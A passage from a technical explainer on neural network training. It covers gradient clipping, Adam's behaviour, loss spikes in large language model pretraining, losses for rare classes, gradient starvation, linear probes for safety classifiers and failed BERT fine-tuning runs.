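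Zhang and colleagues proved that clipping can be arbitrarily faster than a fixed step size. The practical gain depends on how far L₀ is below L, and *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* cites experiments in which L₀ was thousands of times smaller. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) extends the theory to noisy gradients and shows, for convex losses only, that L₁ then just adds a term to the number of steps needed. The theory justifies clipping at cliffs but is less useful at the edge of stability, where the curvature can be high even though the gradient is small.

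When one example dominates the batch, clipping the average gradient also shrinks the contribution of the other examples. Suppose that 31 of 32 examples have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, and that the last, perhaps mislabelled, has a gradient of length 1,600 at right angles to them. The average has a norm of about 50. After clipping to 1, the other 31 examples move the weights about a fiftieth as far as they would have without the outlier, and the update still points almost entirely in the outlier's direction. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging would avoid this, but it requires computing a separate gradient for every example.

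### Warm-up

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six language models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which began pretraining with 3,000 to 4,500 warm-up steps in runs of 450,000 to 1.1 million. Researchers have offered several reasons why warm-up helps:

- In post-norm transformers, Xiong and colleagues blame large gradients near the output at initialisation.
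- Liyuan Liu and colleagues, who introduced the RAdam optimiser in 2019, argued that Adam's early updates are erratic because it has seen too few gradients to estimate their typical size.
- Jerry Ma and Denis Yarats replied in the same year that the early updates are too large rather than too erratic. Adam's first update moves every weight by about η, whatever its gradient. Later, when noise dominates, successive gradients partly cancel in the running average, and a typical update is only about 0.23η (for β₁ = 0.9).
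- The initial sharpness may exceed the 2/η threshold. Small steps then give the network time to reach a flatter region before the step size peaks.

No single explanation of warm-up covers every case. Developers also use it with momentum and large batches, without Adam, so explanations based on Adam are incomplete. But RAdam trained Xiong and colleagues' post-norm model without warm-up, so Adam's early estimates matter in some networks. The largest K2-Horizon model had a second warm-up of 1,000 steps midway through pretraining. The K2 Team had just discarded Adam's running averages and changed the data mixture, and either change could have made smaller steps necessary.

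### What Adam does to a small gradient

For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and changes the weight by −η · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. (This leaves out a correction for starting both averages at zero.)

If every gradient since the start of the run were 1,000 times smaller, m would be 1,000 times smaller and v a million times smaller. The square root of v would also be 1,000 times smaller, so m/√v would stay the same. A layer whose gradients are always tiny can therefore learn as fast as any other.

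By the same argument, Adam cancels the effect of clipping if clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor. Clipping still protects the running averages from rare outliers. With β₂ = 0.999, one gradient 50 times the usual size raises v to 3.5 times its normal value. This nearly halves the weight's next updates, and the effect takes roughly a thousand steps to fade.

The cancellation is exact only if ε is zero and all past gradients shrink by the same factor. If a weight's gradients suddenly become 1,000 times smaller, m adjusts within about a hundred steps, but v needs almost 14,000 steps to fall to the new level at β₂ = 0.999. The updates are too small until v has fallen, and a short fine-tuning run could end before then.

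The constant ε matters when gradients are very small. In a model with 800 million weights, such as HaloGuard, a gradient norm of 1 corresponds to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. If one layer's gradient is a million times smaller, ε is much larger than √v and the layer learns at 0.35% of the normal speed.

The 16-bit number format FP16 rounds values below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in magnitude to zero, so small gradients can be lost before they reach Adam. Developers can avoid this by multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before the backward pass, then dividing the gradients by the same constant in a more precise format.

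BF16, another 16-bit format, covers a much wider range of magnitudes but keeps only about eight binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Training can then stall even though the gradients are normal. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, as the K2 Team did for K2-Horizon, prevents this.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, whose weight vector nearly stopped changing in length once the step size fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team suspected limited numerical precision, but smaller steps change the weights less in any number format, so this observation alone does not show that rounding was the cause.

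Adam amplifies noise along with the signal. Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.001 but varies by about 0.1 between mini-batches. Adam divides both by about 0.1, so the updates have a normal size throughout. After 100 steps, however, the signal has moved the weight by about η and the noise has moved it by about 10η. The signal's contribution matches the noise's only after 10,000 steps.

Adam also cannot restore the influence of an example that contributes almost nothing to the batch gradient. Suppose that, in a batch of 32, 31 examples each have a derivative of 0.1 for some weight. The model is badly wrong on the last example, but its loss has saturated, so its derivative is only 0.0007. That example contributes about 0.02% of the total. Adam rescales the total, so this share stays the same.

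Adam therefore fixes vanishing gradients only when they are small but still carry usable information. It can speed up learning in slow early layers, but it cannot recover differences between inputs that the forward pass has erased. Pennington and colleagues' experiments suggest that it also cannot recover directions that the product of Jacobians has shrunk to almost nothing.

### How the K2 Team counted loss spikes

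The K2 Team published detailed records of loss spikes in both projects. For every step, they calculated

z = (loss − recent median)/(1.4826 × D),

where the median covers the preceding 1% of the run and D is the median distance of the losses in that window from their own rolling medians. For normally distributed noise, the factor 1.4826 turns D into a standard deviation. A step counts as a spike if z exceeds 5. In one K2-Horizon spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15.

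*K2-Horizon* describes a flagship model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, trained in two phases on different data mixtures. The paper groups neighbouring spikes into episodes, each of which ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Half of the episodes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, but in one of the worst, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

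Most of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training, as did 91% of the episodes in K2-Horizon's smallest model. The larger K2-Horizon models had 43% to 67% of their episodes in that part of the run, closer to the 40% that an even spread would give. The K2 Team suspect that the step-size schedule explains the difference, because K2-V2 and the smallest K2-Horizon model lowered the step size gradually during pretraining, while the larger models kept it at its peak. This is plausible, but the smallest model also differed from the larger ones in size, vocabulary and weight decay.

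### What restarts did

For K2-V2, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint only after wide spikes, which they had sometimes seen harm later performance, and continued training through narrow ones. In the K2-Horizon flagship run, the team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, but in 40 cases they went back further, by up to 4,217 steps. The team later discarded the stretches of training that contained 69% of the episodes in the first phase and 35% of those in the second.

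Restarting from the latest checkpoint did not always help. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed ten times from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again within a few steps. Training got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. More spikes soon followed, and near step 200,520 the run resumed more than 40 times from one checkpoint before a rollback to an earlier one worked.

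These repeated failures suggest that the weights or Adam's running averages were already fragile at the checkpoint. A bad batch alone would probably have caused the same spike after the deeper rollback, if the run replayed the same data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from small language models, where skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only delayed the next ones.

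### Does the gradient norm give a warning?

The K2 Team modelled the probability that a spike would begin at each step of the flagship run. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team concluded that the gradient norm gives little warning of a spike, because the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of it.

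Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, reach a seemingly opposite result. In all four of their models, the gradient norm exploded immediately before the loss did, reaching values between 10 and 10⁷. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | *K2-Horizon* flagship | Ren and colleagues' failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 375 billion | 5 million to 3 billion |
| Tokens per update | 34 million | 66,000 to 123,000 |
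| Peak step size | 0.00014 | 0.00035 to 0.001 |
| Kind of event | mostly brief spikes | collapse without recovery |
| Method | odds of a spike at every step | plots of the gradient norm in runs that collapsed |

A rise immediately before failure is consistent with a signal that appears only in the last ten steps. The two groups also asked different questions. Ren and colleagues show that the gradient norm was high before their runs collapsed, whereas the K2 Team estimated how much a high norm raises the risk of a spike, including in the estimate steps that were not followed by one.

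The evidence may still conflict on whether the gradient norm gives early warning. In Ren and colleagues' smallest model, the norm began to grow around step 20,000, and they place the collapse at around step 30,000. If both figures describe the same run, the norm began rising thousands of steps before the collapse. A slow collapse in a tiny model may develop differently from a brief spike in a very large one. The K2 Team measured the norm before clipping, so clipping did not hide an earlier rise from them. Clipping took effect on only 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

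### Proposed causes of loss spikes

Adam can turn a sudden large gradient into an oversized update because v reacts more slowly than m. If a weight's gradients become 1,000 times larger and keep the same sign, its update peaks at about 6.6η after 12 steps with β₂ = 0.999, but never exceeds about 1.1η with β₂ = 0.95. The K2-Horizon runs used β₂ = 0.95 and still spiked, so this delay cannot be the only cause of loss spikes.

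**Normalisation and weight decay.** Halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples the curvature. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) argue in *Weight-norm Criticality* that weight decay could therefore shrink these weights until the curvature passes the stability threshold. If ρ is the curvature multiplied by the squared length of the weights, this happens when their length falls below √(ηρ/2), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 200, the critical length is 1.

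In their experiments, stronger weight decay caused more pronounced spikes in a 187-million-parameter transformer, a ResNet-50 image classifier and small digit classifiers with normalisation. Otherwise similar digit classifiers without normalisation did not spike in this way. In the small normalised networks, spikes coincided with long periods below a version of the critical length that uses the curvature along the gradient. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it may not explain the K2 Team's spikes, because the transformer spiked with weight-decay coefficients of 0.5 and 1, whereas the K2 Team used between 0.05 and 0.1.

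Normalisation might also cause delayed spikes without weight decay. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved this for a linear model in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*. As the fit improves, the gain of the normalisation layer grows and enlarges the gradient for the weights, until a step size that was safe becomes too large. The overshoot increases the norm of the weights, which makes the effective step smaller again. They present this as a stylised case rather than a general explanation.

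**Low-precision arithmetic.** A language model's output layer gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 200 to every logit therefore does not change the softmax's output in exact arithmetic. In BF16, however, numbers between 128 and 256 are spaced 1 apart, so logits of 199.8 and 200.3 both round to 200 and their difference is lost.

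Adam can make the average logit drift. The gradients for the different tokens' output weights add up to zero, but Adam's updates do not, because it rescales the gradients of common and rare tokens differently. To test whether rounding makes training fail when the logits drift, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens. The runs that computed and stored the output layer in BF16 diverged first, and those that kept a 32-bit copy of its weights diverged later. All five runs with a fully 32-bit output layer stayed stable, although their logits also grew.

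Changing only the output layer's precision changed the outcome, which is strong evidence that rounding caused these failures. But the models were small, and the peak step size was 0.1, hundreds of times larger than in the K2 runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to spikes in larger models trained with normal settings. Weight decay delayed this kind of divergence, so stronger decay may prevent this kind of spike while causing another.

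**Loss of rank in weight matrices.** Ren and colleagues measured each weight matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has a stable rank of about 256, and one whose rows are all identical has a stable rank of 1. For a given sum of squared singular values, a lower stable rank means a larger top singular value.

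They found that before collapse, stable rank fell and the Jacobians of neighbouring layers became aligned. This means that the direction one layer stretched most increasingly matched the direction the next layer stretched most. If every Jacobian stretches some vector by a factor of at least M and the alignment between neighbours is at least a (1 means perfect), the product over L layers stretches some vector by a factor of at least (aM)ᴸ/a. With a = 0.8, M = 1.5 and 24 layers, this bound is about 100.

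Every 100 steps, their remedy, MSign, makes all the non-zero singular values of a matrix equal while keeping the sum of their squares unchanged. It prevented collapse in all four models. In the two smallest, applying it only to the attention layers was enough, but applying it only to the feed-forward layers was not. These results support the proposed mechanism but do not isolate it, because MSign changes more than the largest singular value. Ren and colleagues claim only that loss of rank combined with alignment is sufficient for failure, not that it is necessary.

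### What could affect short fine-tuning runs

The evidence on loss spikes comes from training networks from scratch, which for language models means pretraining. But the arithmetic of clipping and Adam is the same in fine-tuning, where an outlier can dominate a clipped batch, Adam's averages can lag behind a sudden change, and small updates can be lost to rounding when weights are stored in BF16.

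Shrinking weights are an unlikely cause of spikes in a short run. With a step size of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01, which are ordinary for fine-tuning, decay shrinks a weight by only 0.3% over 30,000 updates. Over K2-V2's 1.25 million updates, decay alone would have shrunk a weight about 100-fold.

Loss of rank could in principle occur quickly enough, since Ren and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 2,000 steps. However, they trained it with a step size of 0.001, about 100 times the usual size for fine-tuning. MSign would also be a risky remedy for a pretrained backbone, because making all its singular values equal would change what the backbone computes.

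The drift that Chen and colleagues studied should not occur in a classifier with two logits. The gradients for the two sets of output weights are exact opposites, so their squares are equal and Adam moves the two sets by equal and opposite amounts. Rounding can still matter in a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss does not keep the scores near zero, and if they reach 200, BF16 rounds a reward difference of 0.3 to either 0 or 1. Computing the head in 32-bit precision avoids this and adds almost no computation, because the head has only one output.

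## Losses that stop giving a signal, and rare classes

Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. If that derivative gives no useful signal, training stalls whatever the network's depth, initial weights or optimiser.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Squared error on a sigmoid gives almost no gradient for a confident mistake. With ½(p − y)² as the loss, the derivative with respect to the logit is (p − y)p(1 − p), and p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid, is near zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its derivative with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by the slope cancels the denominator and leaves a gradient of p − y with respect to the logit.

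For a harmful example that the model scores at p = 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is about −0.001 with squared error, ½(1 − p)², and about −0.999 with cross-entropy. The squared-error derivative for a harmful example is largest in magnitude at p = 1/3, so the model learns most from moderate mistakes and almost nothing from its worst ones. If gradient descent could adjust the logit directly with a learning rate of η = 1, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 would take 8 steps with cross-entropy and more than 1,000 with squared error.

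The problem is worst for rare classes, because a model trained on mostly harmless data soon gives every input a low probability of harm. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives the same extra factor for a simplified problem with many classes. Learning a class takes time inversely proportional to its frequency with cross-entropy, and substantially longer with squared error on a softmax.

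The problem comes from combining squared error with a squashed output. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found that squared error did better than cross-entropy on most of the datasets and architectures tested, but the final softmax had to be removed first. Without the softmax, the derivative is the output minus the target, so it grows with the error.

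A programming mistake can give cross-entropy the same weakness. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) describes developers who passed probabilities to a loss function that expects logits, which applies the sigmoid twice. The second sigmoid can only output values between 0.5 and 0.73, and the derivative again contains p(1 − p). For the harmful example above, the derivative is about −0.0005. The paper also describes the mistake of applying softmax to a single output. The result is always 1, so no example produces a gradient.

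### Predicting the same probability for every input

Suppose that 1% of the training examples are harmful and a model gives every input p = 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 99%. Its average loss is

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.056.

A model that starts at p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Reaching this constant prediction lowers the loss by 92%, so the loss curve looks like that of a successful run.

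The gradient for the output bias is the average of p − y. Harmless examples contribute 0.99 × 0.01 and harmful ones 0.01 × (−0.99), so the sum is exactly zero. For the weight on a feature x, the gradient is the average of (p − y)x, which equals minus the covariance of x with the label:

−0.01 × 0.99 × (μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the feature's averages over harmful and harmless examples. The model can therefore leave the constant prediction only through features whose averages differ between the classes. If they differ by 1, the gradient has a size of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 on balanced data. It is also noisy, since 72% of random mini-batches of 32 contain no harmful example at all.

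The covariance can be zero even when a feature x separates the classes perfectly. Suppose x is always 0 for harmless examples, and −1 or 1 equally often for harmful ones. The average of x is 0 in both classes, so a linear head on x gets no gradient. The backbone could solve the problem by computing x², but if the head's weight is zero, no gradient reaches the backbone either.

### Remedies for class imbalance

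The simplest remedy is to set the initial output bias to match the class frequency, here ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classifies about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, nearly all of them background. With plain cross-entropy and the usual initial bias, training diverged. Starting every location at a 1% predicted probability of containing an object was enough to make training work. This starting prediction is the same for every example, so it adds no information about the rare class, but it avoids large early updates that would only teach the class frequency. It doesn't affect calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, because the loss is unchanged.

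**Reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class. The safety classifier in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) uses N/(2Nᵧ), where N is the number of examples and Nᵧ is the number in the example's class. If 1% of examples are harmful, the weight is 50 for harmful examples and 0.505 for harmless ones. This restores the gradient of 0.25 from the balanced case, but a harmless example mislabelled as harmful counts 99 times as much as a correctly labelled one. Reweighting also multiplies the predicted odds of harm by 99, so a true probability of 10% becomes 92%.

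**Resampling** changes how often each class appears and has the same average effect. Oversampling repeats the rare examples, which the network may memorise, and undersampling discards common ones.

**The focal loss**, which Lin and colleagues introduced, reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies well. With q as the probability given to the correct label, it is

−(1 − q)ᵞ ln q.

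With γ = 2, the focal loss on an example whose correct class is given probability q = 0.9 is a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss. If a classifier gives every example a 0.01 probability of being harmful, the cross-entropy derivatives of one harmful example and 99 harmless ones cancel exactly. Under the focal loss, the harmful example's derivative is about 3,600 times as large as those of the other 99 combined.

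In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the focal loss reached an average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) of 34.0, compared with 31.1 for the best result with class weights alone. The gain may be smaller for most text classifiers, which have far fewer easy negatives than a detector. Robust losses limit the influence of outliers, and Lin and colleagues note that the focal loss does the opposite. Wrong labels are therefore a particular risk, because a mislabelled example looks like a hard one.

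The next table shows the best constant prediction under each method when 1% of examples are harmful. The further the prediction is from 0.01, the more the method distorts calibration.

| Method | Best constant prediction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with any initial bias | 0.01 | none |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.50 | subtract 4.6 from the logit |
| Resampling to 20% harmful | 0.20 | subtract 3.2 from the logit |
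| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.15 | depends on the predicted value |

These corrections are exact only if the model fits the altered objective well. They matter when operators read the score as a probability or combine it with other scores. A distortion that preserves the order of the examples does no harm if the developers choose a threshold afterwards, as HaloGuard's did.

In recent results on safety classifiers, the best remedy for rare classes varied by classifier. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, fine-tuned five classifiers on prompt–response pairs, of which 3.66% were harmful. They compared six strategies for each classifier and chose one mainly by its recall (the share of harmful pairs caught) on validation data. They chose plain cross-entropy for one classifier, oversampling for two, a weighted loss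 for one and the focal loss for one. They never chose undersampling, which would have discarded about 85% of the harmless pairs. Llama Guard, with the weighted loss, had by far the best test result, but the classifiers also differed in design, so the loss may not be the reason.

### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy, an example that the model classifies correctly and confidently gives almost no gradient. This is a problem if the model is right for the wrong reason. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

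Suppose a harm classifier has two features. One is 5 if a prompt contains a violent keyword and −5 otherwise. The other is 1 if the intent is harmful and −1 otherwise. Both match the label perfectly in the training data. Gradient descent starting from zero keeps the keyword weight five times as large as the intent weight. When the weights reach 1 and 0.2, the logits are 5.2 for harmful prompts and −5.2 for harmless ones, and the gradient for the intent weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0055. Without the keyword feature, the same amount of training would have raised the intent weight to about 1.8.

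The classifier now gives "How do I kill a Python process?" a logit of 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, or a 99% probability of harm. You can't see this problem in the training log, because the training loss is close to zero. If some harmless training prompts had contained the keyword, the classifier would have misclassified them, and their large gradients would have raised the weight for intent.

Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They treat a very wide network as linear in its weights and split what it can learn into separate features of different strengths. Feature A starves feature B if making A stronger reduces the trained network's response to B. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and are weakly coupled. They do not show explicitly that gradients shrink during training, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven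 Visual Learning* (2026) points out.

The simplest experiment used two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a small shift let a straight line separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not change this.

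Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)z² on each logit. This keeps the model from becoming very confident, so examples continue to supply a gradient. Two of their tests used images with a misleading feature:

- In Coloured MNIST, the colour of a digit matched its label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with cross-entropy and 68.4% with the penalty.
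- In CelebA, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Both results are weaker evidence for starvation than they appear. A quarter of the Coloured MNIST labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour predicted the training labels better. Even an ideal learner would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test environment. For CelebA they used a variant of the penalty with separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from correcting the imbalance.

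### Missing features and unused features

A network may ignore a feature because it never learned the feature or because its last layer gives the feature too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. When background and bird always matched in training, accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background, almost as high as a network trained on grey-background pictures. This shows that the network had learned to recognise the birds, even though it relied on the background when there was one.

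That network was pretrained, so it may already have learned the birds' features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture below. They then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's final features using balanced data. When the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier could classify the lower picture almost as accurately as possible. At 100%, the classifier still did well if the lower pictures were digits or clothing, but not if they were cars and trucks.

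This is evidence against the strong version of gradient starvation, in which the other features never form. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also supports this conclusion, because it found that most of the advantage of a training method designed to protect the worst group came from better weights in the last layer. There are exceptions besides the cars and trucks. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut.

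*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026), a later paper, also measures the gradients themselves, in networks that combine several types of input, such as images. When all inputs shared one loss, the dominant type quickly reduced the error and the gradient for the weaker type faded early. Isolating each type's gradient kept the network learning from the weaker type. This is direct evidence that starvation can occur, though these networks are very different from text classifiers.

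A classifier built on a pretrained language model probably has the useful features before training starts, so it may be enough to retrain the head on harmless examples that contain the keywords and harmful examples that don't.

### Linear probes as a test case

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen internal activations of another model. It has only one layer, so its gradients can't vanish through depth. With cross-entropy, its loss is convex, so a zero gradient means no other linear probe would fit the training data better. A probe can still fail in the ways described above.

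If each activation has the same average in every class, a linear probe can do no better than a constant prediction. A strong penalty on the probe's weights also makes its predictions almost constant. For example, suppose that 1% of examples are harmful, the class averages of a standardised feature differ by 1, and the training objective is the average loss plus w², where w is the probe's weight on that feature. Then w settles at about 0.005, or about 0.1 if the loss weights each example by the inverse of its class frequency.

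Some researchers avoid gradient descent. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 examples of each class and takes the difference between the two average activations as the probe's direction. The first gradient step from a constant prediction points in this direction too. Such a probe cannot lose its training signal, because it does not depend on which examples it already classifies correctly. But a keyword still influences the probe in proportion to how much its average differs between the classes.

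When harmful examples are very scarce, discarding harmless ones to balance the data can hurt performance. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails with either 1,750 normal emails or only as many normal emails as spam emails. For the five best probes, the larger set raised the AUC (the chance that a random spam email scores higher than a random normal one) by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage disappeared. The larger set also slightly lowered recall on text messages from another dataset. For their linear probes, a weighted loss worked better than weighted sampling.

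Probes can also learn keywords and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the datasets used in training. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. Paraphrasing the prompts raised this to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of another set of safe prompts, which contained violent-sounding words.

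This shows that the probes relied on wording, which was enough to separate the harmful and harmless training prompts because they came from different datasets. The activations may still have contained information about harm. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the probes on data in which wording and harm do not match, which would have tested whether the activations contained information about intent.

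Developers of other safety classifiers now create such data deliberately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates training examples on both sides of each boundary, including legitimate uses such as journalism and victim support. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding synthetic harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless text.

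The choice of loss also matters for probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The probe scores every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent text, plain cross-entropy pushes the probe's output toward 0.5 on that text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by a softmax of these averages. If the average in a harmful exchange is −4 at the innocent opening and 2 at a later position, the weights are 0.002 and 0.998, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

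Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts got past this probe, and removing either the averaging or the weighting made it worse. With this weighting, the probe's worst mistakes still produce a gradient, whereas squared error on a sigmoid would make it nearly vanish. The weights always add up to 1, so if the probe gives a very low score to every position in a harmful exchange, the derivatives of the loss still add up to nearly −1.

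## Why fine-tuning a pretrained model into a classifier can fail

Some fine-tuning runs end with a classifier no better than one that always predicts the most common class, even though the backbone starts with useful features and cross-entropy gives a full-size gradient on confident mistakes. Researchers call these "failed runs". Whether a run fails can depend on the random seed alone, which sets the head's initial weights, the order of the training examples and the units that dropout switches off.

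### Failed runs in BERT

In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, a 24-layer language model that Google released in 2018. They used small English-language tasks and 25 random seeds per setting. The smallest task, RTE, has about 2,500 training examples. The model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and always giving the more common answer is right 53% of the time. They trained with the settings that BERT's developers had recommended: three passes through the data, mini-batches of 16, and a step size that rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 10% of updates and then falls to zero.

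With these settings, the average accuracy on RTE was 50.9%, so most runs probably learned nothing useful. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the average score was 45.6 with a standard deviation of 25.6. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on CoLA. The average and standard deviation are roughly what would result if a quarter of the runs scored 0 and the others about 61.

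Mosbach and colleagues found that the training loss stayed close to ln 2 throughout ten failed runs on RTE. The models had failed to fit even their training data, which rules out overfitting because that would have lowered the training loss.

They then plotted the gradient norm of each layer for one failed run and one successful run. In the failed run, gradients stayed sizeable in the top layers but vanished in the lower layers. In the successful run, gradients were also small for about the first 70 updates but then grew. By the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. Two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, showed the same pattern.

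### Two explanations that did not hold up

At the time, many researchers blamed these failures on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues measured how well three failed and three successful models could still fill in missing words, the task on which BERT was pretrained. They then restored the original weights of the top layers, one layer at a time. The failed models had forgotten much more than the successful ones, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the skill.

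The failed models had therefore forgotten a skill without learning a new one. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed optimisation caused the forgetting, not the other way round. Forgetting is also common in ordinary classifier training. *CLSGen* (2026) found that a language model trained only to classify began to lose its ability to generate text as soon as training started.

Small datasets, the other common explanation for unstable fine-tuning, led to few failures when training ran for enough updates. Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets down to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed with three passes through the reduced data, but only one run failed across all three tasks when they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset. On a fourth dataset, SciTail, three passes through 1,000 examples gave an average accuracy of 69.8% with a standard deviation of 17.9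 points, while 71 passes gave 87.5% and 0.9 points.

Models trained on 1,000 examples were still less accurate than those trained on the full data, but the small number of updates, rather than the small dataset, caused the failed runs.

### The missing bias correction

Adam's running averages m and v both start at zero, so they are too small at first. After t updates with gradients of a constant size, m has reached a fraction 1 − β₁ᵗ of its proper value and v a fraction 1 − β₂ᵗ. Standard Adam divides each average by its fraction. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this bias correction multiplies the update by

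√(1 − 0.999ᵗ)/(1 − 0.9ᵗ).

Adam's bias correction multiplies the first update by 0.32, the tenth by 0.15, the hundredth by 0.31 and the thousandth by 0.80. Without it, the first update is 3.2 times larger than in standard Adam and the tenth is 6.5 times larger. BERT's developers left the correction out, and several widely used software libraries copied their version.

Warm-up keeps the earliest updates small anyway, so the excess matters most when warm-up ends and the step size peaks. The formula gives the following values for mini-batches of 16 and a warm-up over 10% of the run.

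| Run | Updates | Warm-up updates | Update size at the end of warm-up, relative to standard Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 3 passes | 189 | 19 | 6.3 |
| RTE, 3 passes | 468 | 47 | 4.6 |
| RTE, 20 passes | 3,120 | 312 | 1.9 |
| QNLI (105,000 examples), 3 passes | 19,641 | 1,964 | 1.1 |

This helps to explain why the number of updates mattered so much. In a short run, the step size peaks while the missing correction still makes every update several times too large. Most of that excess has gone by the time the step size peaks in a long run. A long run also has more time to recover from a bad start, so the missing correction may not be the whole explanation.

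*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared training with and without Adam's bias correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. The correction made results vary far less between seeds on all four tasks. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The paper also retested several earlier remedies, such as penalties that keep the weights close to their pretrained values. Most of these helped less than originally reported once Adam included the correction, which suggests that they had partly been compensating for its absence.

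### The recommended recipe

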